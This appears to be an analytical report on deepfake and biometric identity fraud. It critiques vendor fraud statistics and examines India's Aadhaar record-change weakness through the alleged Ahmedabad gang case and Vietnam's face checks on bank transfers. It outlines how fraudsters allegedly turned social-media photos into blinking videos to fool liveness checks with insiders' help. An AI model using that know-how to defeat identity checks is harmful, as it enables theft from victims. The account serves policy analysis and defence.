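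Veriff's face-check certification may be a poor guide to how the check performs on cheap phones. FIDO Alliance lists only two phones for the certified check, the iPhone 16 and the Samsung Galaxy S25, both premium models. Budget phones generally run Android. Most injection attacks target Android phones, according to a testing expert named Allgrove in Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance*. Veriff's separate certificate for detecting forged documents covers passports from India, Brazil and South Africa, but no national identity card from any of the six countries.

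FIDO requires 25 to 40 percent of test participants to come from each of three bands on the Monk skin tone scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest. In a group of 25, that means roughly six to ten people in the darkest band. If the software consistently rejects 1 in 10 people with dark skin, a test that includes eight people with dark skin has a 43 percent chance of including none of those it rejects.

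An average can also hide the problem. If software rejects 10 percent of people in the darkest skin-tone band and 1 percent of everyone else, and that band makes up 30 percent of those tested, the overall rate is 3.7 percent, close to the result for Aware's product. In a country where most people have dark skin, the overall rate would be nearer 10 percent.

According to the FIDO Alliance's FAQ, its certification assesses performance by skin tone, age and gender, but the rules make separate results for each group optional. A company that wants them must test at least 245 people and keep wrongful rejections below 6 percent in every group. The results do not show whether the software accepts more impostors or misses more fakes in some groups than in others. All participants over 50 count as one age group, so good results for people in their fifties could hide poor results for people in their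 eighties.

The experiments do little to fill the gap. The gesture study involved one ethnic group, and Amada and colleagues trained their detector on Korean faces. The detector's AUC fell from about 0.95 on Korean videos to 0.76 on the celebrity videos, but the two collections differ in people and forgery methods, so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the faces. Virtual-camera and motion tests do not examine the face, so skin tone does not affect them, but their errors may vary with the phone.

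FIDO's rules let a company and a laboratory agree to test additional groups. A regulator in Nigeria or Indonesia could therefore ask for results from local participants using phones sold there.

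## What the fraud statistics measure

A testing laboratory can calculate a missed-attack rate because its staff know which faces are fake, but a bank doesn't know which of its applicants are. Most published figures on AI identity fraud therefore come from companies that sell identity checks and count the attempts their own software flagged. To interpret such a figure, readers need to know what the company counted, what total it divided by, and what it sells.

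### Shares of rejected checks

Smile ID sells identity checks to banks and lenders across Africa. Its *2026 Digital Identity Fraud in Africa Report* covers more than 200 million checks that the company ran in 2025. Of the checks it rejected for suspected fraud in southern Africa, 47 percent had a selfie that did not match the claimed identity. In another 40 percent, the company suspected spoofing, which means using a photo, a video or an altered face in place of a live one.

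The 87 percent is therefore a share of rejected checks, not of users. The company rejected 20 percent of checks in remittances, the region's riskiest industry, so it rejected at most 20 percent across the region. That means the 87 percent represents at most about 17 percent of all checks.

The figure also does not show how much of the suspected fraud involved AI. A selfie may fail to match because a thief is using somebody else's card, or because a genuine customer's photo is ten years old. A spoof may be a printed photograph. Smile ID says that deepfake attempts in the region "averaged 2%" in 2025, but does not say of what. It also counted just over 3,000 a month by the end of the year. If these were 2 percent of all checks, the region would account for only about 150,000 checks a month, less than 1 percent of the company's traffic. They are more likely to be 2 percent of rejected checks,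 which would mean that about one in 20 suspected spoofs was a deepfake.

Press coverage dropped these distinctions. Biometric Update attributed the whole total to AI in its headline, *87% of failed biometric verifications in Southern Africa due to AI spoofing*. Smile ID's analysts also reviewed several thousand fraud cases and concluded that 69 percent involved AI-made or AI-altered faces. The company does not explain how it chose those cases, which are a tiny part of the roughly 44 million checks it rejected that year, but TechCabal's headline was *69% of Africa’s biometric fintech fraud is now AI-generated, says report*.

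Regional comparisons also depend on how companies check customers' identities. In East Africa, where many companies rely on photographs of documents, Smile ID attributes 60 percent of its rejections to document problems and 8 percent to spoofing. In southern Africa, where customers use selfies to log in and recover accounts, it attributes 40 percent of rejections to spoofing. Fraudsters in southern Africa may be more advanced, but companies there also run more face checks.

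Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) attributes one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes and the rest to simpler tricks, such as masks and photos of screens. The figures cover only the attempts to cheat a face check that Entrust detected between September 2024 and September 2025. Entrust adjusted the data for its mix of clients and industries, and it cautions that the results may not match the wider market.

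Deepfakes can make up a large share of detected fraud but still appear in only a tiny share of identity checks. In Entrust's data for the previous year, deepfakes made up 24 percent of fraud attempts on checks that ask the user to move, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *One Deepfake Digital Identity Attack Strikes Every Five Minutes*. Entrust's *2026 Identity Fraud Report* gives a fraud rate below 0.1 percent for its own check of this kind. If that rate counts detected attempts, fewer than 1 in 4,000 of these checks involved a deepfake.

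### Growth from a small base

Entrust's *Top Fraud Trends and Considerations For 2025* (2024) reports that deepfake attempts rose by 3,000 percent between 2022 and 2023. Without the starting number, the percentage gives almost no indication of the size of the problem, because a rise from 10 detected deepfakes to 310 and a rise from 10,000 to 310,000 are both 3,000 percent increases.

Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, which covers the year to August 2026, reports that deepfakes rose by 2,200 percent in the Americas, 462 percent in Europe and 116 percent in Asia Pacific. Even after this growth, the Americas had the smallest share of the three regions.

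Entrust's growth figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. The company reported a deepfake attack every five minutes in 2024 (*Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes*), and by 2026 it was detecting one every three minutes. That is a rise of about 67 percent in two years, yet Entrust reports a 165 percent rise in the second year alone. For that to be true, the rate in 2025 must have been about one every eight minutes. Deepfakes would then have become rarer between 2024 and 2025, but Entrust reported a 58 percent increase in deepfaked selfies over that period. A change in definitions or customers could explain the mismatch.

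A count can also grow because a company does more business. The number of injection attacks Entrust recorded rose by 224 percent, but attacks as a share of checks rose by only 40 percent. Both figures can be right if the company ran about 2.3 times as many checks. Banks need the rate to decide how strict to be, but police need the count to decide how many investigators to hire.

Even a raw count of attempts does not show how many people are behind them. In one month of 2025, Smile ID traced more than 160,000 attempts to 100 faces, an average of about 1,600 each, so one group can move the figures for a whole region. Smile ID has also misstated the growth in its counts. It recorded 21,000 duplicate fraud attempts in 2023, 52,000 in 2024 and 126,000 in 2025. The company said, and IT-Online repeated, that the 2025 figure was nearly triple the total for the previous two years, but it was 1.7 times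 that total.

### A count of ordinary software flaws

Misleading numbers also come from noncommercial research. In work for the Alan Turing Institute funded by the Gates Foundation, Awudu and colleagues counted "deepfake-relevant" weaknesses in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public list of software flaws. Their total rose from 4,208 in 2020 to 10,500 in 2024.

Cross-site scripting flaws made up 7,443 of the 10,500 and account for 83 percent of the increase. These flaws occur when a website fails to clean up what a user types, which lets an attacker plant code that runs in another visitor's browser. Awudu and colleagues include them because an attacker could use one to put a deepfake on a trusted page, but one could equally be used to plant a false login form or steal a password. The other six categories are also general web and software faults, and none concerns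 a face match or a liveness check.

The method also distorts the count. A flaw with two labels counts twice. One category, improper input validation, fell from 808 flaws in 2020 to 103 in 2024 and to none in the first nine months of 2025. The people who label the flaws had probably changed their practice, since programmers did not stop making that mistake. Awudu and colleagues acknowledge that such lists do not yet fully capture face morphing and deepfake injection. Their count is a reasonable argument for keeping government websites patched, but it does not include attacks or losses.

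### Attempts, successes, police cases and money

An attempt is any effort to cheat an identity check, and companies can count only the attempts they notice, such as the 8,065 injection attempts that one lender recorded. An attack succeeds when the check accepts the fake. A police case begins when an officer registers someone's complaint. Money lost is the amount that the victim or bank fails to recover.

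Confusing these measures can produce absurd totals. Awudu and colleagues cite estimates of nearly 3 million AI-driven synthetic identities in Britain and a loss of £15,000 per confirmed case. Multiplying the two gives about £45 billion, which is 38 times the £1.17 billion they cite for all British fraud losses in 2023. Very few of those identities can have caused a loss of £15,000.

India is an example of how far official fraud counts can differ. Kashmir Life's *Cyber Fraud Losses Hit Rs 13002 Crore* and TaxGuru's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026) both use Reserve Bank of India data that the finance ministry gave parliament. Deccan Chronicle reported a third series, from the Reserve Bank's annual report, which covers only frauds of at least 100,000 rupees, according to HDFC Sky. The Pioneer's *Telangana ranked first in cyber fraud* (2026) gives the police figures.

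| Official Indian count | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital payment frauds, broad count | 2.82 million | 2.76 million | 2.42 million in ten months |
| Digital payment frauds in banks' fraud returns | 293,239 | 144,855 | 5,997 |
| Card and digital payment frauds of at least 100,000 rupees | 28,836 | 13,332 | 293 |
| Police cases of cyber fraud | | 29,758 (calendar year 2024) | |

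The central bank changed its rules in July 2024, and banks now report only the cases they conclude were frauds on the bank itself. This change explains the apparent 98 percent fall in fraud in the banks' returns over two years. The broader count of fraud was on course for about 2.9 million cases in 2025–26, slightly more than two years earlier.

Police recorded roughly one case for every 90 in the broad count. Telangana, a state with about 3 percent of India's population, accounted for 64 percent of the police cases. Its police probably register complaints more readily than police in other states do.

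Banks report the amount involved in each fraud, not the amount victims lost after refunds, as Kashmir Life's *Digital Payment Frauds Touch Rs 4,457 Cr In 11 Years, Govt Says* points out. The National Crime Records Bureau, which compiles the police figures, keeps no data on money lost or recovered.

India's authorities also do not single out AI, so their statistics cannot show how many frauds involved a fake face. The crime bureau has no separate figures for AI-driven cybercrime, according to FinTech BizNews' *Rs54.89 Bn Saved In Over 17.82 Lakh Complaints* (2025). The national cybersecurity agency does not classify incidents that way either, according to NewsMobile's *Govt Lists Measures To Counter AI-Driven Cyberattacks In Rajya Sabha*.

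### Who gains from a high or a low number

Companies that sell fraud detection benefit when customers are worried about fraud. Techpoint Africa's *How artificial intelligence is industrialising digital identity fraud across Africa* is labelled "exclusive", but it was written by the team at Smile ID, which sells fraud detection.

Sellers can also present falling fraud as a reason for concern. Smile ID rejected 29 percent of checks for suspected fraud in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025. Entrust's document fraud rate fell to 2.5 percent, the lowest in the eight years of its reports. TransUnion, a credit bureau that also sells fraud prevention, reports in its *H1 2026 Update* (2026) that suspected digital fraud in Africa fell to 2.6 percent in 2025. All three companies argue that the remaining fraud is more sophisticated. They may be right, since simple fakes are the easiest to deter. Entrust's evidence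 is that "medium" sophistication fakes rose from about 2 percent of document fraud to 39 percent in a single year, but a change in how its staff grade documents could account for some of that jump.

Better detection also raises the count. Smile ID caught nearly 90 percent of its suspected frauds in 2025 through software built into its clients' apps, up from 15 percent in 2023. That software can detect virtual cameras and tampered phones, which the company could rarely see before. Some of the recent growth in recorded injection attacks may therefore come from wider monitoring.

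Banks have an incentive to settle fraud cases quietly. Entrust reports that 56 percent of banking customers would switch banks after a fraud incident. A bank that admits a fake passed its check may also become responsible for the loss.

Fraud statistics leave out fakes that nobody detects. If an invented person takes out a loan and disappears, the lender may record an ordinary bad debt. Awudu and colleagues cite a 2019 Federal Reserve estimate, made before today's image generators existed, that synthetic identities caused up to 20 percent of credit losses at some American institutions. Vendors cannot count the fakes their own checks miss either. A check that has caught 900 fakes has faced 1,000 if it catches 90 percent of them and 3,600 if it catches 25 percent.

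Published fraud totals can include many genuine users who were rejected and miss fakes that passed, so they may be too high or too low.

### Cases that do not rely on vendors' percentages

The best evidence that the threat is real comes from specific cases. In Nigeria's university entrance fraud, police made arrests and investigators found about 190 AI-assisted face morphs, a finding that does not depend on any company's detection rate.

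Official warnings are also evidence of AI fraud, though many concern crimes other than defeating identity checks. In 2025 the South African Reserve Bank warned of a deepfake video in which its governor, Lesetja Kganyago, appeared to promote a fake investment. Zimbabwe's central bank also issued an alert about an AI-generated scam that misused its governor's identity. India's IT ministry told the Delhi High Court that scams using AI content were increasing, according to ThePrint. These warnings show that criminals in these countries have generative AI tools and use them for money, but deceiving investors with a video is a separate task from fooling a liveness check.

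Other cases did not need AI. Smile ID's report includes a 2025 Ugandan case in which someone allegedly used a forged national ID to try to steal more than $100,000 from a bank. India's central bank attributes the growth in payments that victims are tricked into making largely to social engineering, meaning manipulation of the victim, and to instant transfers. Deepfake detection alone would miss much of this fraud.

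Rarity is still a weak reason to ignore fake faces, since a single one can corrupt a record in a national register.

### What a usable national statistic would need

Statistics on deepfake fraud first need a definition of "deepfake". The Indian ministry told the court that the term has no fixed definition, since it can mean a face swap, a cloned voice or something else. A regulator could ask banks, lenders and phone companies to record whether each fake was AI-made and, separately, whether it was shown to the camera or injected directly into the software.

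Each company would then report how many checks it ran, how many it rejected, and how many separate people and devices were behind those rejections. It would report these figures separately for opening accounts, approving payments and changing records. For each confirmed fraud, it would give the date of the attack and the loss after recoveries.

The regulator would also have to check the software's decisions. Investigating a random sample of rejected users would show how many were genuine, and investigating a random sample of accepted accounts would give some idea of how many fakes got through. If investigators examined 3,000 new accounts and found no fakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A country that opens 10 million accounts a year could still have up to about 10,000 fake ones, so the sample would have to be larger or concentrate on risky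 accounts.

Test attacks can help estimate, at lower cost, how many fakes a bank misses. Suppose the regulator's testers submit fakes to a bank and the bank stops 90 percent of them. If the bank also caught 900 fakes from criminals that year, it probably let through about 100 more, provided that the criminals' fakes were about as hard to detect as the testers'.

When definitions change, the regulator should publish the old and new series side by side for at least a year. This would have explained India's 98 percent fall. The regulator could also publish national totals without naming individual banks, so that a bank that reports fraud honestly does not look worse than one that reports nothing.

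## India: face checks for changing an Aadhaar record

The phone number linked to an Aadhaar record receives the holder's one-time codes, so a fraudster who replaces the number gets the codes. The fraudster can use a code to open DigiLocker, the government's online wallet for documents such as driving licences and tax cards. The codes and documents together can satisfy a bank's e-KYC check, allowing the fraudster to open an account in the victim's name and receive loans through it.

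The linked number also lets the holder find out that somebody is trying to use her identity, because she receives a code she didn't request. After a thief changes the number, the thief receives those codes instead.

Many services ask for both a face and a code on the theory that a thief who can get past one check will fail the other. Suppose a fake face passes one time in 50 and a thief can get hold of a code one time in 100. If the two are independent, both succeed one time in 5,000. But if a face check alone is enough to change the phone number that receives the codes, the thief has a one in 50 chance of passing that check and getting the codes too. The same fake will probably pass again wherever the same software checks it.

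UIDAI can't solve this by always requiring a code from the old phone, because people lose phones and let SIM cards lapse. Those people have to use a fingerprint or face check instead, usually at a service centre. For the newer route, through UIDAI's app, Mathrubhumi's *UIDAI is enabling residents to update their Aadhaar-linked mobile numbers from home* describes a one-time code plus a face check, and Outlook Money's *UIDAI to discontinue old Aadhaar app soon* tells users to set up the app with the number already on their record. A thief using the app would therefore seem to need the victim's SIM as well as the victim's face.

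The app has made changes much more common. About 1 million people had used it to replace their mobile number by mid-February 2026, less than three weeks after its launch, according to PIB's *Aadhaar App sees strong public adoption and everyday utility* (2026), a government press release. By late June the figure was almost 4 million, according to IANS's *Aadhaar app crosses 3.1 crore downloads, 40 lakh people update mobile number* (2026). In July UIDAI let people change their linked email address the same way, so a holder's two main channels for receiving a warning can now both be changed in one app. More than 250,000 people updated their email in two days, according to IBC World News' *UIDAI launches free mobile email update feature* (2026).

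### The Ahmedabad case

Police in Ahmedabad, the largest city in the western state of Gujarat, say a gang used a fake face to change a businessman's linked number. They had arrested four people by 28 April 2026 and seven by 8 May, when an eighth suspect, from the state of Assam, was still at large, according to Lokmat Times' *Social media photos to fake loans* (2026). Police had announced no convictions, and the details that follow are their allegations.

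The gang allegedly began by looking for people with money. It took tax numbers from business registration websites and used them to download credit reports, which show a person's phone number and creditworthiness. It then used Telegram bots to identify the phone number linked to each target's Aadhaar. The gang took photographs from payment apps and social media, including WhatsApp, Google Pay and Instagram, although one officer told reporters that it had used Aadhaar photographs.

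Police say the gang then used consumer AI tools, including Google's Gemini and Meta AI, to turn a still photograph into a clip of the victim blinking. Members showed the clip to an Aadhaar update kit, the equipment service-centre operators use to change records. NDTV reported that the kit accepted the clip as a live face and that the gang replaced the linked phone number without the victim receiving a code.

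The kits came from people who ran Common Service Centres, local outlets that provide government services for a fee. According to Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested*, one operator supplied kits to the others for a commission. A second passed on the kit used to change the businessman's number and earned a commission on each transaction. Police in another district had already booked him over fake Aadhaar cards. The Ahmedabad police say they recovered the kit.

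Once the number was changed, the gang allegedly accessed the victim's DigiLocker, replaced his email address, uploaded forged documents and opened bank accounts. DeshGujarat's *AI Deepfake Aadhaar Scam Exposed in Ahmedabad; Four Accused Nabbed* (2026) names IDFC First Bank, Kotak Mahindra Bank, City Union Bank and Jio Payments Bank among those involved. The gang then applied for online loans and moved the money through several accounts.

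The gang borrowed a modest 25,000 rupees in the businessman's name, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ahmedabad* (2026), and police put its usual loan at 25,000 to 50,000 rupees and its yearly takings at 1 to 1.5 million rupees. If all of that came from loans, the gang took out 20 to 60 a year. Small instant loans probably attract less scrutiny than large ones, and a victim may not find out for months.

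The police accounts differ. In most of them, the fake video fooled the update kit. But Lavina Sinha, the deputy commissioner in charge of the cybercrime branch, told reporters in late April that the gang first changed the number, then entered DigiLocker, and then made an AI video from the victim's photograph to open an account. If her order is right, the gang may have used the video to pass a bank's check and changed the number some other way, or it may have used a video at both points. Police attributed the technical work to a man from a service centre in Gujarat in April, and to a student from Assam in May.

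The accounts also differ on how the victim found out. Sinha said he noticed that his codes had stopped arriving for two days. Gujarat Samachar, citing the police complaint, says he discovered the change when he tried to use an Aadhaar service for business paperwork, while DeshGujarat reports that strange loan enquiries in his credit report revealed the fraud. All three may have happened. A trader who receives codes every day notices when they stop, but someone who gets one a month would learn of the fraud only later, from a credit report or a debt collector.

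Many outlets reported the story, but they relied on the same few police briefings, so the amount of coverage adds little confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes the case with the words "reportedly" and "purportedly". Police say they told the Aadhaar authorities about "serious loopholes". UIDAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or disputed the account. It should be able to settle the main uncertainty, because its records should show which kit changed the number, which operator was logged in, and whether the kit had checked a face.

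### What the fake face did and what the insiders did

On the police's main version, AI was necessary for one step, and possibly useful for a second:

| Step | How the gang allegedly did it | Did it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose victims and collect their data | Tax websites, credit reports, Telegram bots, social media | No |
| Reach the update system | Service-centre operators, for a commission | No |
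| Pass the live-face check | Blinking video made from a photograph | Yes |
| Receive the one-time codes | SIM card in the gang's hands | No |
| Open accounts and take loans | Codes, DigiLocker, forged documents | Perhaps, if a bank also checked the face |
| Move the money | Bank accounts whose holder took a commission | No |

Besides providing access, the insiders removed a human check. Showing the camera a video on a screen is a presentation attack, and an honest operator would stop it on seeing a phone where the customer should be. With the operator in on the scheme, only the liveness check could stop the fake, and blinking was apparently enough to pass it. A gang can prepare a blinking clip in advance, but a randomly chosen movement would have required a live face swap or a lucky guess.

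UIDAI has long treated the resident's own biometric as its protection against dishonest operators. In 2018 journalists reported that a software patch was circulating among Aadhaar enrolment operators. Biometric Update's *Conflicting accounts of possible Aadhaar breach as UIDAI extends virtual ID deadline* says the patch let operators skip their own biometric login, switched off the location check and loosened the iris check, making it easier to fool with a photograph. UIDAI called the reports baseless. It said that no operator could create or update an Aadhaar unless the resident gave a biometric (The Hans India, 2018).

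That safeguard works as long as an operator cannot produce the resident's biometric without the resident. An operator can now do this for the face with a blinking video made from a profile picture. Unlike the 2018 patch, this requires no tampering with UIDAI's software. Fingerprints are not fully secure either, since criminals have copied them from land records that state governments put online. But faces are easier to get, because most people's are already on the internet, while a fingerprint has to come from a leak like this.

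An outsider with no help from a service centre would have had a harder time, because he would have needed control of the old SIM to use the app or would have had to impersonate someone in front of an honest operator. Either tighter control of the kits or a better liveness check would alone have blocked this gang, though the liveness check would have had to keep up with new fakes. Controlling the kits looks more dependable, because UIDAI can count them and trace each change to an operator but cannot predict what fakes future video generators will produce.

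### UIDAI's and the Home Ministry's response

UIDAI had been expanding face checks quickly for two years before the arrests. Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Doubles from 100 Crore to 200 Crore Transactions* puts total transactions at 500 million by mid-2024, 1 billion in January 2025 and 2 billion on 10 August 2025. A face check needs only a phone camera, and it helps people whose fingerprints have worn away through age or manual work.

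In 2025, UIDAI invited developers to propose tools that would detect deepfakes, masks and other spoofs in real time or close to it, with applications open until 15 November, according to Digital India's *UIDAI Seeks Real-Time or Near Real-Time Attack Detection Solutions to Defeat Deepfakes*. The tools had to work across demographic groups, devices and surroundings, which a laboratory certificate for two premium phones cannot establish. The deadline passed more than five months before the first Ahmedabad arrests.

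In February 2026 UIDAI announced AI models that search for people who have enrolled twice, and software that checks applicants' documents against the issuing source (PIB, *The Invisible Shield*, 2026). Both defend against invented people and forged papers, but they would do little to catch a thief who alters one field in a genuine person's record. A programme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws followed in March, according to a list of press items in UIDAI's *Aadhaar in prints*.

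UIDAI's head of engineering, Barada Prasad Sabut, described a more relevant defence at a summit in February. In remarks published by The Sociable, he said UIDAI contacts the resident to ask for confirmation when an authentication attempt looks suspicious. This could have protected the Ahmedabad businessman if the message had reached his old number before the change took effect, since the thief controlled the new one.

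On 10 June 2026 a unit of the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre issued a national advisory on deepfakes. Press accounts of the advisory do not mention the Ahmedabad case, but the methods are similar. Fraudsters collect footage of a face from public posts, or persuade people to blink, turn their heads and speak during fake job interviews and video calls, then build a digital copy from the recording. The unit listed face checks, liveness checks, video interviews with bank staff and account recovery as possible targets, according to IANS's *AI deepfakes emerging as new threat to financial systems, warns Centre* (2026).

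The job-interview trick could help fraudsters pass gesture challenges. A recording of someone turning their head and smiling is much more useful for this than a profile picture, and a fraudster who knows which movements an app may request can ask the victim to perform all of them.

The unit urged banks and financial technology companies to add deepfake detection immediately, and told the public to lock their biometrics, watch for unfamiliar logins and treat a sudden loss of phone signal as a possible theft of their number. The New Indian Express' *MHA warns against rising AI deepfake fraud targeting banks, fintechs* (2026) gives much the same list. All of this advice is addressed to companies and individuals, and none of it would change who can get an update kit. The unit also said that its references to identity systems "do not imply vulnerabilities or compromise" of any particular one,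 so the advisory can't count as official confirmation of what the Ahmedabad police alleged.

UIDAI took its largest step on 9 September, when it released a software development kit (SDK) that lets other organisations build the Aadhaar face check into their own Android and iPhone apps, so users no longer have to switch to a separate app. The SDK includes a liveness check and encrypts the data it captures, according to Prokerala's *UIDAI launches Aadhaar Face Authentication SDK and Sandbox* (2026). UIDAI also released a sandbox with it, a closed test environment where a bank can rehearse the whole process, including what happens when the network drops or a digital signature is invalid.

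Small lenders should gain most from this, since they can replace a weak liveness check with UIDAI's. But a fake that beats UIDAI's check will work in every app that uses it, and criminals can study the software on their own phones. UIDAI would have to update the software everywhere at once. At the launch, UIDAI chairman Neelkanth Mishra called the contest with fraudsters a "cat-and-mouse game" (Rediff, *How UIDAI Is Using AI To Outsmart Aadhaar Fraudsters*, 2026).

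Mishra also said that partner banks would be able to run authentication on their own servers instead of sending each request through UIDAI's central systems, according to the state broadcaster's report *UIDAI launches new software to simplify Aadhaar Authentication* (News On AIR, 2026). This would reduce the load on those systems and help Indians abroad, who cannot currently authenticate because of location restrictions. It could also make fraud harder to spot. If one phone tried 40 identities at 15 banks, a central service could detect the pattern, but each bank would see only two or three of the attempts. How much of this oversight UIDAI loses depends on what the banks must report back.

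The SDK is for organisations that check identities, and it does not directly affect the equipment used to change Aadhaar records. In October UIDAI tightened the rules for changing the holder's name. Mehta (2026), writing in Gujarati for the newspaper Gujarat Samachar, reports that correcting a data-entry error now requires an affidavit, a new surname after marriage or divorce has its own form, and major changes require a notice in the official gazette. A thief who wants somebody's codes has no reason to change the name. The Reserve Bank's 2025 amendment to its customer-check rules, which followed the Supreme Court's Pragya Prasun judgment, addresses a different failure of the same technology, which is that some people cannot perform a liveness test.

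### Who can use a biometric lock

When a holder locks their biometrics, UIDAI refuses every fingerprint, iris and face check on the record until they unlock it. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, the Home Ministry's unit called the lock the "strongest defence" against this kind of remote identity theft, and the Ahmedabad police recommended it too. If the lock also applies to update kits, as the police advice implies, it would have blocked the blinking video, however realistic.

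Few people seem to use the biometric lock. TaxGuru reports that 357,000 people had locked or unlocked their biometrics in the new app by mid-February 2026. That was about 2.5 percent of those who had downloaded it and roughly one in 3,750 Aadhaar holders. The count leaves out anyone who used UIDAI's website or the older app, but it includes people who only switched a lock off.

The app had 31 million downloads by late June, equal to only 2.3 percent of Aadhaar holders. One phone can carry up to five people's profiles, so a son can manage his parents' locks, but even if every download covered five people, almost nine in ten holders would be left out. Setup requires a smartphone and a working SIM with the number on the record. Someone whose linked number lapsed years ago cannot receive the code needed to install the lock, and gets no warning when a thief replaces the number.

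Even people who can use the lock may find it a nuisance. Since 1 October 2026, households have had to pass an Aadhaar biometric check to buy subsidised cooking gas, according to *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India’s digital ID mandatory* (Burt, 2026). A family that keeps its record locked has to unlock it for each refill and remember to lock it again. *UIDAI plans Aadhaar reforms for Indians abroad as it broadens domestic use* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that UIDAI plans to extend biometric checks to more services. Families would have to unlock their records for those too.

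People who forget to unlock their biometrics can fail a fingerprint check. In a written reply to the Parliament of India, the government listed the biometric lock among the common causes of failed checks, along with old age and manual labour. The law requires organisations to offer another way of proving identity, but a busy shopkeeper may not, and a forgotten lock could become another reason people leave ration shops without their rations.

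The biometric lock is often least practical for the people with the most to lose. Many villagers withdraw cash through the Aadhaar-enabled payment system, in which an agent uses a small device to check the customer's Aadhaar number and fingerprint. A thief with a copied fingerprint needs no code, and the victim may first learn of the theft when the bank reports the withdrawal. Gujarat Cybercrime's *Aadhaar AePS Fraud Awareness* therefore recommends locking biometrics before any fraud occurs. A salaried worker in a city, who pays by phone and rarely gives a fingerprint, can do this with little inconvenience. A pensioner who uses her thumbprint to withdraw cash has to unlock her biometrics every time, possibly on a relative's phone.

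The lock also depends on the phone number it is supposed to protect. Outlook Money's instructions for the app call for a one-time code, with a face check only "if required". A thief who first persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM might be able to install the app and remove the lock. Locking would still force the thief to get past the phone company as well as the face check, and it would have stopped a gang that started with the update kit, as this one allegedly did.

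UIDAI could get much of the benefit with a narrower lock that blocks changes to the record but not ordinary checks. It could switch this on for everybody, since changes are rare. App users replaced almost 4 million phone numbers in about five months, while organisations ran roughly 14 billion Aadhaar checks, or some 3,600 for each change. Stricter tests for changes would therefore inconvenience few people, though the same tests would be intolerable at a ration shop. UIDAI could also hold each change for three days and send a message to the old number. People who had lost their phones would have to wait, but the Ahmedabad businessman would have been warned before his number was replaced.

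## Vietnam: face checks on bank transfers

Vietnam's best-known face check applies to outgoing bank transfers. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, ordered it in December 2023 through Decision 2345 (Ngân hàng Nhà nước Việt Nam, *Quyết định 2345/QĐ-NHNN năm 2023 triển khai giải pháp an toàn*, 2023), and most banks had to apply it from 1 July 2024. Customers must pass the check before sending more than 10 million dong (about $380) at once or a total of more than 20 million in a day.

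Pham Anh Tuan, who heads the central bank's payment department, said the aim of the face checks was to stop fraudsters from using accounts they had rented, bought or borrowed (VietNamNet, 2024). Such an account is much less useful to a fraudster if every large transfer out of it requires a scan of the holder's face.

### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a woman sends 8 million dong in the morning and 9 million at noon. Each transfer is under 10 million and the total is 17 million, so a one-time code is enough. In the evening she tries to send another 5 million, which would bring the day's total to 22 million, so the banking app opens the camera to check her face.

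The bank can check the customer's face against the data in her ID card's chip, through her VNeID account, or against a picture it already holds. With a stored picture she doesn't need her card, but the bank must already have checked that picture against the chip or VNeID. All three methods therefore rely on the state's record of her face, so an invented face on a forged card would fail. For customers whose older cards have no chip, the central bank told banks to use biometric data the banks had already stored, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam.

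| Transfer to another person | Minimum proof |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 million dong, with a running total of 20 million or less | One-time code, or the phone's own fingerprint or face unlock |
| Above 10 million, or taking the running total past 20 million | Face check against the chip, VNeID or the bank's verified picture |
| Above 500 million, or a face-checked transfer that takes the day's total past 1.5 billion | Face check plus a code tied to that transaction, a FIDO login or a secure digital signature |

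For transfers in the middle row, the decision encourages banks to ask for a code as well but does not require it. Once someone is inside the app, a face check can be all they need to send up to 500 million dong (about $19,000).

After the woman passes the check, her running total resets to zero, so she can send another 20 million dong that night in small transfers using only codes. Purchases from merchants the bank has vetted need no face check until the day's total passes 100 million dong.

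The decision also requires a face check before a customer's first transaction on a new phone. A thief who has stolen a password and can intercept codes would still need the victim's face to use the account from his own phone. If he controls the victim's phone, for instance through malware, he can take up to 20 million dong a day without a face check.

Most transfers do not need a face check. On the interbank system's busiest day in the first week, just over 8 percent of 26.3 million transactions, or about 2.2 million, needed one, according to the State Bank of Vietnam. The rest went through with codes as before. A few banks had minor congestion on the first day.

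### The before-and-after figures

Tuan announced the first results on 26 September 2024. Fraud cases had halved to 700, and the number of accounts linked to fraud had fallen by 72 percent to 682. By August 2025, VietNamNet had reported a 59 percent fall in fraud and theft cases involving individuals and a 52 percent fall in accounts receiving the money, both compared with the period before July 2024.

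The second fall in receiving accounts is smaller than the first, but the two figures may not be comparable because the first announcement did not say which months it was comparing. If both announcements used the same baseline, the number of such accounts went from 28 percent of its old level to 48 percent, a rise of about 70 percent in under a year. That would be consistent with a rule that worked well until criminals adapted.

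Several other things changed in the same period. Banks matched the biometrics of 38 million accounts by September 2024 and of 120.9 million customer records by mid-2025. From 1 January 2025, individuals without biometrics on file could transfer money only at a bank counter. The central bank also tightened the rules for opening and using accounts, cards and e-wallets, according to Deposit Insurance of Vietnam's *Hoàn thiện hành lang pháp lý trong thanh toán trực tuyến*. Some banks were closing dormant accounts, and some had begun warning customers about suspicious recipients. Such warnings at BIDV, a large state-owned bank, led 40,000 customers to stop a transfer within two months, according to SGGP's *Banks, regulators tighten security as high-tech fraud escalates* (2025).

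The most plausible alternative explanation is the mass matching of accounts to ID chips. An account opened with a forged card has no genuine chip to match, so it fails when the bank asks for one, even without face checks on transfers. A country could get that benefit by re-verifying its bank customers once, a much smaller commitment than checking faces on 2 million transfers a day. The Vietnamese figures cannot separate the two effects.

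In the rule's favour, the number of non-cash payments grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2025, so fraud per payment probably fell by more than the raw counts did.

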